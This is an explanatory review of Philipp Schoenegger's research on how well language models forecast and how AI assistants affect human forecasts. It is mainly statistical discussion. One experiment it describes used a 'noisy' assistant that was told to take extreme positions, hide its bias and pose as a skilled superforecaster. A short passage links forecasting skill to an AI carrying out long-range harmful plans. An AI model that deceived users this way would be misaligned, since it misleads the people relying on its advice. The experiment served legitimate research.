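# Philipp Schoenegger's research on AI forecasting and AI-assisted human prediction

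## Who is Philipp Schoenegger, and how did he first test an AI at forecasting?

Philipp Schoenegger is a behavioural scientist who studies how well large language models predict world events and how consulting one affects people's own predictions. A large language model is an AI system that learns from text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and hold conversations. Between 2023 and 2025, Schoenegger and his co-authors ran some of the first tests of such models on events that had not yet happened. They study judgmental forecasting, which means giving probabilities or estimates for future events by weighing evidence instead of extending a data series with a statistical formula. An analyst who reads the news and puts a 30% chance on a ceasefire by June is making a judgmental forecast.

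Schoenegger came to AI from philosophy and economics. According to the London School of Economics (LSE) staff page *Dr Philipp Schoenegger*, he completed a PhD on moral decision-making at the University of St Andrews in 2022. During his PhD, he held fellowships at the Forethought Foundation, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. His early research included work on how charities communicate, dark personality traits and the reform of scientific practice. He then worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasters, before joining LSE's Behavioural Lab as a research officer. *Dr. Philipp Schoenegger*, a profile by the International Panel on the Information Environment, describes him as a postdoctoral researcher there, working on judgmental forecasting and language models.

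His first paper on language models, written with Peter Park and Chongyang Zhu in early 2023, examined their use in psychology research. It reported that a model's answers to psychology questions varied much less than people's. He turned to forecasting that autumn. The bibliography dblp lists under his name three later forecasting papers with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-wrote *Superforecasting*. By December 2025 Schoenegger had moved to Microsoft AI, the affiliation printed on *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen et al., 2025). *It's About Time* analysed 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant.

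### How forecasters keep score

In a forecasting tournament, many people predict the same events, and the organisers score the predictions once the outcomes are known. Researchers call entrants who do unusually well in one tournament after another superforecasters. A group's median or average forecast tends to beat most of its members' forecasts, because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. This effect is called the wisdom of the crowd, and it makes a tournament's median forecast hard for any single forecaster, human or machine, to beat.

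Good forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. To predict whether a US senator under indictment will resign within the week, they would first look up how many indicted senators have resigned that fast, and then consider the details of the case. Good forecasters are also well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen. But a forecaster who gave the base rate every time could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in telling which events to expect.

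The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster with no information.

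Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If something never happens, a forecast of 95% gets a penalty of 0.90, while a forecast of 60% gets 0.36. The formula also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. If an event's true chance is p, a forecaster who states f can expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can affect only the second, which is zero when f equals p and grows as f moves away from p.

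### Why the questions had to be live

By 2023 language models were passing bar exams and medical licensing exams. These results were hard to interpret because the models had learned from huge amounts of internet text, which might have included the exam questions and answers. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) give the example of a model that answers an organic chemistry question correctly. The model may understand the chemistry, or it may be reproducing an answer from its training data, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. They concede that understanding is difficult to distinguish formally from memory, because whatever a model understands also came from its training data. Their practical test is whether the model's ability carries over to questions it cannot have seen.

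A question about the future meets that condition, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast.

Researchers can partly test a model's forecasting with old questions, by choosing events that happened after its training ended. This is much quicker than waiting for outcomes, but information about the outcomes can leak in. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such test on 177 past questions. Leakage was plausible there, partly because Google had misdated some of the articles that the system retrieved, and an article published after the event can contain the outcome. Live questions prevent this kind of leakage, but researchers must wait for every answer and get only as many questions as a tournament asks.

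### GPT-4 in the Metaculus tournament

Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in the Quarterly Cup on Metaculus, a website where members of the public compete at forecasting. The tournament ran from July to early October 2023. It had 51 questions, and 843 people made at least one prediction. Schoenegger and Park used only the 23 yes-or-no questions, because other formats would have required a person to turn GPT-4's answers into a full probability distribution, and that person's choices could have affected the result. The 23 questions included whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon, whether the Black Sea grain deal would be revived before October, and whether the United Auto Workers would call a strike against a big Detroit carmaker by mid-September.

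The researchers started a separate chat for each question and opened each one with the same prompt. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster with a strong record and asked for a probability between 0 and 100% and a short rationale. The rationale had to cover reasons for and against, comparable past events, base rates, other people's forecasts and different perspectives. Some of these requirements came from earlier research that linked complex reasoning and the use of base rates to accuracy in human forecasters. After the prompt, the researchers pasted in the background information, the exact rules for deciding the outcome and the question itself, all as they appeared on Metaculus.

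GPT-4 made one forecast per question and never revised it. When it gave a range, the authors used the midpoint. They compared each forecast with the crowd's median at the end of the same day, so that people could not benefit from later news. On a typical question, 37 people had forecast by then, so GPT-4 was compared with this smaller group rather than all 843 entrants. Before seeing the data, the authors had publicly committed to their main comparison, between GPT-4's average accuracy and the crowd median's.

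The crowd was much more accurate than GPT-4, with an average Brier score of 0.07 against 0.20, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = .003). The crowd's forecast was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. It was on the correct side of 50% for 22 of them, against 16 for GPT-4. The statistical test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated questions. A paired test, which compares the forecasts question by question, would usually be more sensitive, so the choice of test is unlikely to explain the gap.

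The comparison with blind guessing is much less certain. GPT-4's average score of 0.20 was better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .23), and the authors conclude that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. With only 23 questions, the study had little power to detect a difference. GPT-4's scores varied widely between questions (the standard deviation was 0.18), so the 95% interval around its average runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.28. That range includes both a forecaster slightly worse than guessing and one with real but modest skill. GPT-4 would have needed a score of about 0.17 for the difference to be statistically significant. Two of the questions were also about who would be leading Gabon on 30 September, so the study provides somewhat less evidence than 23 unrelated questions would.

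### Was GPT-4 merely too cautious?

One possible explanation was that GPT-4's forecasts were too close to 50%, which would lead to mediocre scores even if they usually favoured the correct outcome. Schoenegger and Park wondered whether this had happened because OpenAI had adjusted the model using people's ratings of its answers.

They looked into this in an exploratory analysis, chosen after the data were in. GPT-4's forecasts were bunched together more than the crowd's, with a spread of about 21 percentage points against 29 (42% and 58% of the scale's midpoint). But a formal test found no significant difference (p = .47), and they report that their data do not support the explanation. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate pull towards the middle. The variation in GPT-4's scores is better evidence against extreme caution. A model that always stayed near 50% would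 score close to 0.25 on every question, so GPT-4 evidently made some forecasts far from 50%, and some of those were badly wrong.

The study also found no sign that GPT-4 did relatively better or worse on questions that took longer to resolve.

A more plausible explanation is that GPT-4 lacked recent information. Its knowledge stopped at the end of its training and it could not search the web in this experiment, while human entrants could read that day's news. The background text from Metaculus supplied only some of what it was missing. The result therefore applies to GPT-4 working from a short briefing, and it is unclear how much of its weaker performance came from poor judgement and how much from outdated information.

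The design also gave GPT-4 an advantage on some questions, where the crowd's median was already public and the researchers included it in the prompt. GPT-4 could have copied that median. Its accuracy on these questions did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the others (p = .085), which the researchers interpret as a sign that the problem was the model's own forecasting. This is weak evidence, because the comparison splits only 23 questions into two even smaller groups.

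### The combined score of 0.13

Schoenegger and Park also tried to estimate how accurate a mix of human and machine forecasts might be. They used Bayesian model averaging, which weights each source by how well it fits the outcomes, and gave GPT-4 a weight of 0.467 and the crowd 0.533. They report a combined Brier score of 0.13, significantly better than 0.25.

The formula in the paper produces this number by averaging the two Brier scores (0.467 × 0.20 + 0.533 × 0.07 = 0.13), not by scoring a combined forecast. An average of two numbers falls between them, so the result had to be worse than the crowd's 0.07, however useful GPT-4's forecasts might have been. It beat 0.25 mostly because the crowd was accurate.

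To find out whether GPT-4 had anything to add, one would average the forecasts on each question and then score the result. This can give a quite different answer from averaging the forecasters' scores. Suppose two events both happen. Forecaster A gave them 90% and 50%, and forecaster B gave them 50% and 90%. Each has an average Brier score of (0.01 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.13, so the average of their scores is also 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% for both events and a score of 0.09, which is better than either forecaster's own score. The gain comes from their disagreement. In general, if forecast f has weight w and forecast g has weight 1 − w, averaging the forecasts gives a Brier score that is lower by w(1 − w)(f − g)² than averaging their scores with the same weights.

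So the combined score doesn't test whether mixing people and models helps. The authors thought that a model as weak as GPT-4 was unlikely to improve a crowd's forecast. They may have been right, but the 0.13 score is not evidence that they were. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) later averaged the actual forecasts in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*.

### What the authors concluded for jobs and for safety

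On 9 November 2023, Schoenegger and Park discussed the wider implications of their result for a general audience in an LSE blog post, *Who is the better forecaster humans or generative AI?* Their first point was that the result cast doubt on AI taking over, in the near future, the many jobs in business, policy and law that depend on predicting what will happen. This was reasonable for GPT-4 without access to news, but it was bound to become outdated quickly because an employer could supply the news and OpenAI could release a better model.

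Their second point was that an AI pursuing a goal at odds with human welfare would be a greater threat if it could plan far ahead, which requires forecasting. Since GPT-4 forecast poorly, they saw little danger for the time being of an AI carrying out long-range plans that would harm people.

The link between forecasting and planning is sensible, but the evidence for the conclusion is thin. The tournament's questions covered news events within a single three-month period, and GPT-4 could not look anything up or revise its answers. A system carrying out a plan could do both. By the same argument, models that forecast better may also plan better, and models have improved. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that leading models had overtaken the general public. Schoenegger and his co-author had warned against complacency for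 this reason, and urged researchers to keep tracking how well AI systems forecast.

They also saw that comparing one forecast from one model with the median of several dozen people's forecasts wasn't quite fair. In their paper, they partly answer this by suggesting that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may already contain something like a crowd, but GPT-4's result gives that idea little support. In both the paper and the blog post, they proposed combining the forecasts of many models, which would make the comparison fairer.

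## Can a group of language models match a human crowd?

Schoenegger and his co-authors tried the group approach in a later Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, they took the median forecast of twelve language models and compared it with the median of a human crowd. A group of models whose forecasts are combined into one is called an ensemble. The paper came out as a preprint and then, in November 2024, in *Science Advances*, with the same main results.

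### Twelve models, 31 questions

The ensemble included the leading models of late 2023, such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and much smaller ones from companies in France, China and elsewhere. Some of the twelve were closely related. GPT-4 took part both with and without web search, Google's PaLM 2 both directly and through the Bard chatbot, and Solar was a variation of Meta's Llama 2. Three of the twelve had internet access.

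The tournament supplied 31 yes-or-no questions, including whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024, whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 and whether at least four of nine European cities would have a white Christmas. Forecasters, including one of the paper's authors, wrote the questions, but Metaculus staff reviewed each one.

Within 48 hours of a question opening, the researchers put it to every model three times, with a prompt much like the one from the 2023 study. That should have produced 1,116 forecasts. They obtained 1,007, because some services failed and some models refused certain topics. The ensemble's forecast was the median of the answers. (The methods section describes a median of all the individual answers, and a later passage describes a median of the twelve models' own medians. The two can differ slightly.)

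Suppose five models give an event probabilities of 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The median is 60%, which gets a Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Raising the top forecast from 90% to 99% would leave the median at 60%, so one extreme forecast has little effect.

The researchers recorded the human crowd's median forecast at the end of the day on which the models answered, or at the end of the second day if the models answered on the first. The paper's crowd size of 925 counts everyone who made at least one prediction during the tournament, but only people who had already forecast a question could affect its early median.

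### The scores

The ensemble had an average Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .85). The ensemble also did significantly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question (p = .026), which GPT-4 had failed to do in 2023. The researchers had preregistered their main comparisons, as in the 2023 study.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration index |
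|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | 0.19 | 0.071 |
| Falcon-180B | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Coral | 0.38 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Human crowd | 0.19 | not given |

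A score of 0.20 is modest. A forecaster who gave the correct outcome 55% every time would get about the same.

The ensemble scored better than nine of its twelve members, but its advantage over them was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Much of its lead over the average member came from one very poor model, Coral, made by the Canadian company Cohere. The twelve scores average 0.23, or 0.21 without Coral. Using the median usefully protected the ensemble from Coral's errors, but there is little sign that many moderate errors cancelled out.

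The calibration index groups forecasts of similar size and measures the squared gap between the average forecast in each group and how often the events happened. A lower index is better. The authors judged most of the models poorly calibrated and the ensemble overconfident, although only Falcon had a better index than the ensemble. With 31 outcomes spread over several groups, luck strongly affects these numbers. A better-calibrated model is also not always more accurate, since Falcon was much better calibrated than GPT-4 but clearly less accurate.

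### A lean towards yes

The models' average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and his coauthors suggest that the models may have a version of acquiescence bias, people's tendency to answer yes whatever the question.

Taking the median does not correct a bias that all the models share. If each of the five forecasts in the example above is ten points too high, the median is 60% when it should be 50%. The preprint included a claim that taking the median could counteract the bias, but the journal version omits it.

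The evidence for the lean toward high forecasts is also weaker than it looks. The authors report that the average forecast was significantly above 50%, with a test statistic of 86.20. That figure is consistent with comparing forecasts on a 0 to 100 scale with 0.5 instead of 50. Against 50, the statistic is about 11, which is still far beyond chance. But an average above 50% is not an error in itself, so the lean has to be judged by the gap between the forecasts and the outcomes. If the average forecast of 57% had been right, about 18 of the 31 events would have happened. Only 14 did, and a count that low would occur by chance about one time in ten.

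Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found the same tendency in a larger test. On 568 resolved Metaculus questions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

This is not necessarily acquiescence. A model might also overestimate change because news reports mostly cover things that happen, or because it lacks information about how little time is left. One test would be to ask both whether an event will happen and whether it will fail to happen. A model that favours yes would give too high an answer to both. Schoenegger and his co-authors did not try this, but Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, did something similar with legal texts. He asked five models the same questions in several forms, including "do you agree" and "do you disagree". In English, the models leaned towards no,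 and four of the five did so even when no meant agreement. Braun's result doesn't contradict Spiro's, because judging a contract clause is quite different from forecasting, but it does make a general habit of saying yes an unlikely explanation.

### Did the models rival the crowd?

The paper's subtitle says that the ensemble's accuracy can "rival" the human crowd's, but 31 questions are too few to tell whether the two crowds are equally accurate or one is moderately better. The p-value of .85 means that a difference this small would be common in either case. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from the ensemble being 0.07 better to its being 0.09 worse. The human crowd's own lead over constant 50% answers, which score 0.25, was only 0.06. Its scores varied so much between questions that this lead has a p-value of about .09, so the human crowd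 would have failed the test that the ensemble passed.

Failing to find a difference does not establish equality, so the authors added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen margin in either direction. They set the margin at half a standard deviation of the scores, a conventional "medium" effect, which came to 0.081. The data ruled out larger gaps in both directions (p = .017 and p = .040). But the test was exploratory, and a margin defined this way grows with the noise in the scores and isn't based on how large a gap would matter to someone using the forecasts.

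Lawrence Phillips, Peter Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, criticized the margin in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (September 2024). They pointed out that a forecaster who always answers 50% would score within 0.081 of this human crowd. They also noted that 0.081 is larger than the gap on another platform between superforecasters' combined forecasts (0.146) and those of all participants (0.195), the kind of gap that made superforecasters famous. They further objected to the small number of questions and to the lack of web access for nine of the twelve models. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since much of their work would be obsolete if simple prompting were enough.

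FutureSearch is right about the margin, except that constant 50% answers would not have passed the formal test on these 31 questions. The test requires the whole plausible range of the gap to fit inside the margin, and here that range reaches about 0.12. FutureSearch also went too far in writing that the study did not support the claim of no statistical difference. The preregistered test does support that claim, though the claim is much weaker than "rival" suggests.

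Phillips and Mühlbacher had already helped the authors find and correct a coding error in the equivalence test, and the authors thank them for this in the preprint. The journal accepted the paper in October 2024, after the critique. In the final version, the authors stress that the margin is wide and call the number of questions a substantial limitation. They do not discuss the critique and do not seem to have published a separate reply.

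There are two more reasons to question the word. GPT-4, the most obvious single model to choose at the time, scored 0.15 on its own, which was better than the ensemble. The human crowd was also weak. In the 2023 study, the crowd scored 0.07 and beat GPT-4, which scored 0.20. The ensemble also scored 0.20 here, but this time that was enough to tie with the crowd. The questions were different, so scores from the two tournaments are not strictly comparable, but the ensemble tied mainly because the people did much worse. They had at most about two days to research and revise their forecasts, and on 15 of the 31 questions they could not yet see the crowd's combined forecast.

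Groups of models lost to stronger human opposition. In the third quarter of 2024, the median forecast of ten professional forecasters beat that of nine leading AI systems on 113 questions (p = .036), according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared the average forecast of fifteen models with prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The market's error was about half the models' (Brier scores of 0.132 and 0.266), even using prices from August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Douven sees no conflict with Schoenegger's earlier study, because traders who bet repeatedly and react to one another are much harder to beat than volunteers making early forecasts. Douven's models also received only a bare statement, whereas Schoenegger's team supplied background information and detailed rules for deciding each outcome.

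### How much do more models help?

Combining forecasts improves accuracy less when their errors are more similar. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average zero, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The Brier score of their average forecast is r + (1 − r)/n times the score of one forecaster. Twelve forecasters cut the score by 64% if r is 0.3, but by only 21% if r is 0.77. With r at 0.77, the cut can't exceed 23%, however many forecasters are added.

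The second value is the correlation Spiro measured between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. He asked about past events, some of which the models may have seen in training, but the correlation was just as high (0.78) after he removed the suspicious cases. He contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. That comparison is less secure, because some shared error is unavoidable when an unlikely event happens and every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

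In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them, so using better models does not solve the problem of shared errors. One likely reason for the overlap is that the models learn from much the same internet text.

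When models' errors are this similar, a simple combination of their forecasts tends to be slightly better than the average model and worse than the best one. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports that averaging seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches improved on the average model by only 0.0047. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that every ensemble did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in a contest to predict which business ventures would succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern outside forecasting, with a majority vote of fifteen models getting 84% of questions right and the best model getting 91%. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model that was.

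An ensemble can still be useful when its best member beats it, because nobody knows for certain in advance which model that will be. Combining several models reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. It is also cheap, at around a dollar per forecast according to Schoenegger and his co-authors.

Combining models' forecasts using weights learned from past questions can work better than taking a plain average. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used data from ForecastBench, a continually updated test of forecasting, to see whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. A plain average did so for 6% of 1,121 pairs, and learned weights did so for 28%. Groups of more than two models did little better. Because the weights did not have to add up to one, they could also lower every forecast to correct a bias towards yes that the models shared. The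 researchers report that adjusting single models in this way did not generally explain the gains.

Douven's results are a reason for more caution. On 94 questions whose answers none of his fifteen models could have seen in training, the median scored 0.343 and the mean 0.313, both worse than the 0.25 that constant 50% answers would score. Learned weights lowered the score to 0.241. He attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors, and the weights did follow those differences more closely than they followed accuracy. But 0.241 is barely better than 0.25, so much of the improvement could have come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50%.

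The choice of models matters more than the number in the group. For *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a London forecasting company, had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and give no margins of error, so the ranking could change on new questions.

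Combining repeated forecasts from one system helps for a different reason. A model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, and averaging removes some of this random variation but not the model's consistent errors. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean or median of ten forecasts from the same system was substantially more accurate than one picked at random. Metaculus's own simple forecasting programs make five forecasts per question and submit a combination. One of these programs came second in Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025.

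### Showing the models the human forecast

The second study in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could make use of human forecasts, which have different errors from the models' own. It used the same 31 questions but a longer prompt, which included advice drawn from research on superforecasters and asked for a range of probabilities. The researchers took the midpoint of the range as the forecast. They then told the model the human crowd's median, reminded it that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and invited it to revise its forecast. They did this three times per question with each model.

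GPT-4's average Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The models changed their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd, and narrowed their ranges when the crowd's median already lay inside them. Both patterns are consistent with sensible updating, but the larger changes would also occur if a model always moved part of the way towards any number it was given.

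So the authors compared the revised forecasts with a simpler method, averaging the model's first forecast with the human median. This method averages the forecasts before scoring them, unlike the combined score in the 2023 paper. It scored 0.13 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude 2, better than the models' own revisions. (The journal version adds a figure of 0.12 for simple averaging without making clear how it relates to the other two.) The differences were statistically significant, but the test counted three runs on the same question as separate evidence, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

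The models therefore became more accurate after seeing the human forecast, but simply averaging the human and model forecasts worked better. These scores cannot be compared with those of the first study, because the researchers had to wait for Metaculus to reveal each crowd forecast, which gave the human forecasters more time and information. The researchers report no separate score for this later human median, so it is unclear whether adding a model's forecast made the crowd more accurate.

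## What happens to people's judgement when they talk to a language model?

After showing human forecasts to models, the researchers gave people a model to consult. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether 991 people forecast better with a good AI assistant or a deliberately bad one than with a weak chatbot that gave no forecasts. Both assistants seemed to help, and the 2025 journal version had the same main results. In a later experiment, Schoenegger and a larger team had a model argue for wrong answers in a quiz, and people did worse than they would have done alone.

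### A good assistant and a bad one

On 21 November 2023, the researchers asked people they had recruited online to make six numerical forecasts about the end of December. The questions covered the Dow Jones Transportation Average, Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power that runs its network), the dollar's value in roubles, and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, of commercial flights in operation and of new AI papers on a preprint site. Participants earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100 each.

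Everyone had to open a chat page resembling ChatGPT and send at least one message. After that they could use it as much or as little as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants:

- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, with a prompt telling it to start from base rates, break problems into parts, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range. (*Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book, supplied much of the advice, though *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) later found that such prompts add little to a model's own accuracy.)
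- The "noisy" assistant was the same model, but its prompt told it to ignore base rates, take an extreme position and admit no uncertainty. The prompt also told it to hide its bias and pose as a superforecaster with a strong record.
- The control group had an older and much weaker OpenAI model, with instructions not to forecast at all.

The answers came in different units, so the researchers put the errors on a common scale. For each question, they took the absolute difference between a person's forecast and the outcome, moved the most extreme 5% of errors at each end closer to the rest, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors. If that standard deviation were 2,000 index points, a forecast that missed by 1,000 would score 0.5. They then capped scores at three standard deviations. They had planned to adjust extreme values only in the control group, but outliers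 made the groups' averages differ by up to a thousandfold on some questions, so they adjusted them in all three groups.

The mean error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the noisy assistant (28% lower). Both reductions were statistically significant (p < .001). The researchers had expected the superforecasting assistant to beat the noisy one, but found no significant difference between them (p = .39).

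This was odd, because the noisy assistant was bad at forecasting. When the researchers asked both assistants the six questions directly, the superforecasting assistant was closer to the correct answer on every one. The noisy assistant's estimate of the number of migrants was nearly six times the true figure.

### The Bitcoin question

The errors on individual questions show where the tie came from.

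| Question | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar in roubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Mean of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

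Participants had to answer the hash-rate question in terahashes per second, a unit few people know. Many gave numbers that were far too low, and some seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The noisy group's median answer was about 100,000 times higher and happened to be closer to the truth.

Without this question, the superforecasting assistant cut the error by about 40% and the noisy one by 29% (p = .024 for the difference). The authors find this analysis plausible but stress that they chose to drop the question after seeing the data. People with the noisy assistant still did better on two of the remaining five questions, the transport index and the number of flights.

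### Why would a bad assistant help?

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the control group's assistant was less capable and was also barred from forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the design does not isolate the cause of the gain.

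A simpler explanation is that both GPT-4 assistants gave people a rough idea of the size of the answer. Few people know whether to expect ten thousand commercial flights or ten million. Even a biased estimate can keep them from guessing wildly, and the noisy prompt required the assistant to give a number in every forecast. On the flights question, the noisy assistant's own estimate was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of only 0.03. Errors were scaled by the spread of the control group's guesses, and presumably some of those guesses were so far out that a 46% miss counted as a very small error. The authors also report that most of the noisy group's advantage came from having fewer errors at the upper limit.

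The group medians point the same way. The researchers calculated them to check whether an assistant might harm the wisdom of the crowd by giving everybody the same number. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice did improve individuals while making the crowd worse. Here the result depended on the Bitcoin question. With it, the average median error was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the noisy one. Without it, the figures were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the noisy assistant went from best to worst. The authors conclude that there was no consistent harm to the crowd. (Their description leaves it unclear whether they measured the error of each group's median forecast or the median of its members' errors. Only the first would let high and low guesses cancel.)

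Excluding Bitcoin, the control group's mean error was 0.67 and its median was 0.15, so a minority of very bad answers accounted for much of the mean. The noisy assistant lowered the mean to 0.47 but raised the median to 0.28, apparently because it prevented some of the very bad answers but made ordinary ones less accurate.

### Skill and difficulty

In other work, such as customer support and programming, AI assistance has often helped weaker workers most. The researchers expected the same in forecasting, but their more and less skilled participants benefited almost equally (p = .95 and p = .99 for the two assistants).

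This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. The researchers judged skill from three short questions, one of which asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world within about six weeks, which is practically certain. In the control group, the people classed as skilled did not forecast significantly better than the rest (p = .23). Because the measure barely predicted accuracy, it cannot show much about whether skilled forecasters gain more or less from help than others do.

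The assistants' benefit did not differ significantly between easy and hard questions either. Participants had rated only two questions as hard, the ones about migrants and Bitcoin. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the noisy assistant helped significantly less on the one remaining hard question than on the easy ones (p = .004).

### The missing group

Everyone in the experiment had an AI assistant. The researchers gave the control group a chatbot they considered no more useful than free tools, so that all participants would put similar effort into the task. They think it unlikely that people would have done better with no assistant, but acknowledge that their data cannot rule it out.

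The 24% and 28% therefore measure the advantage of a strong assistant that forecasts over a weak one that does not. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites them as the improvement people get from a GPT-4-Turbo assistant, and argues that the standard set by human experts is rising because experts use models too. That may well be true, but the experiment is poor evidence for it because the participants were online volunteers and the control group also used a chatbot.

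### Is human help only temporary?

The authors compare forecasting with chess. Drawing on an essay by Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, they divide the history of computer chess into three periods. Before 1994, people were much stronger than machines. For about the next ten years, people could still improve a machine's play, and after 2004 machines were much stronger. If forecasting follows the same course, people will improve AI forecasts only until the models outperform them at nearly everything forecasting requires.

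By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who could not discuss and update them as superforecasters normally do. Even equal accuracy would not settle the chess question, because a weaker forecaster who makes different errors can still improve a combined forecast. The useful evidence comes from studies that combine people and models.

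Those studies disagree. *AIA Forecaster* tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market's prices, but a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, so the traders' judgement added something to the system's forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, adding the best human expert's predictions about business ventures to the best model's brought no gain. Felipe Csaszar, a co-author of that study, said in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* that they were not claiming forecasting's "chess moment" had arrived, and noted that the field has no recognised champion for a machine to beat.

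Both studies combined forecasts that people and machines had made separately. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people work with a model and included the comparisons that the 2024 experiment lacked. In her pilot study, 78 people worked in teams of three, with or without a model, to forecast questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Four models also forecast alone. The people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and the models alone scored 0.055.

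Ming divided the 42 people who had a model into three types by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted its answers scored 0.104. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% every time. The other nine, who explored the question back and forth with the model, scored 0.038. These scores average about 0.136 when weighted by group size, which is slightly better than people alone and far worse than the models alone.

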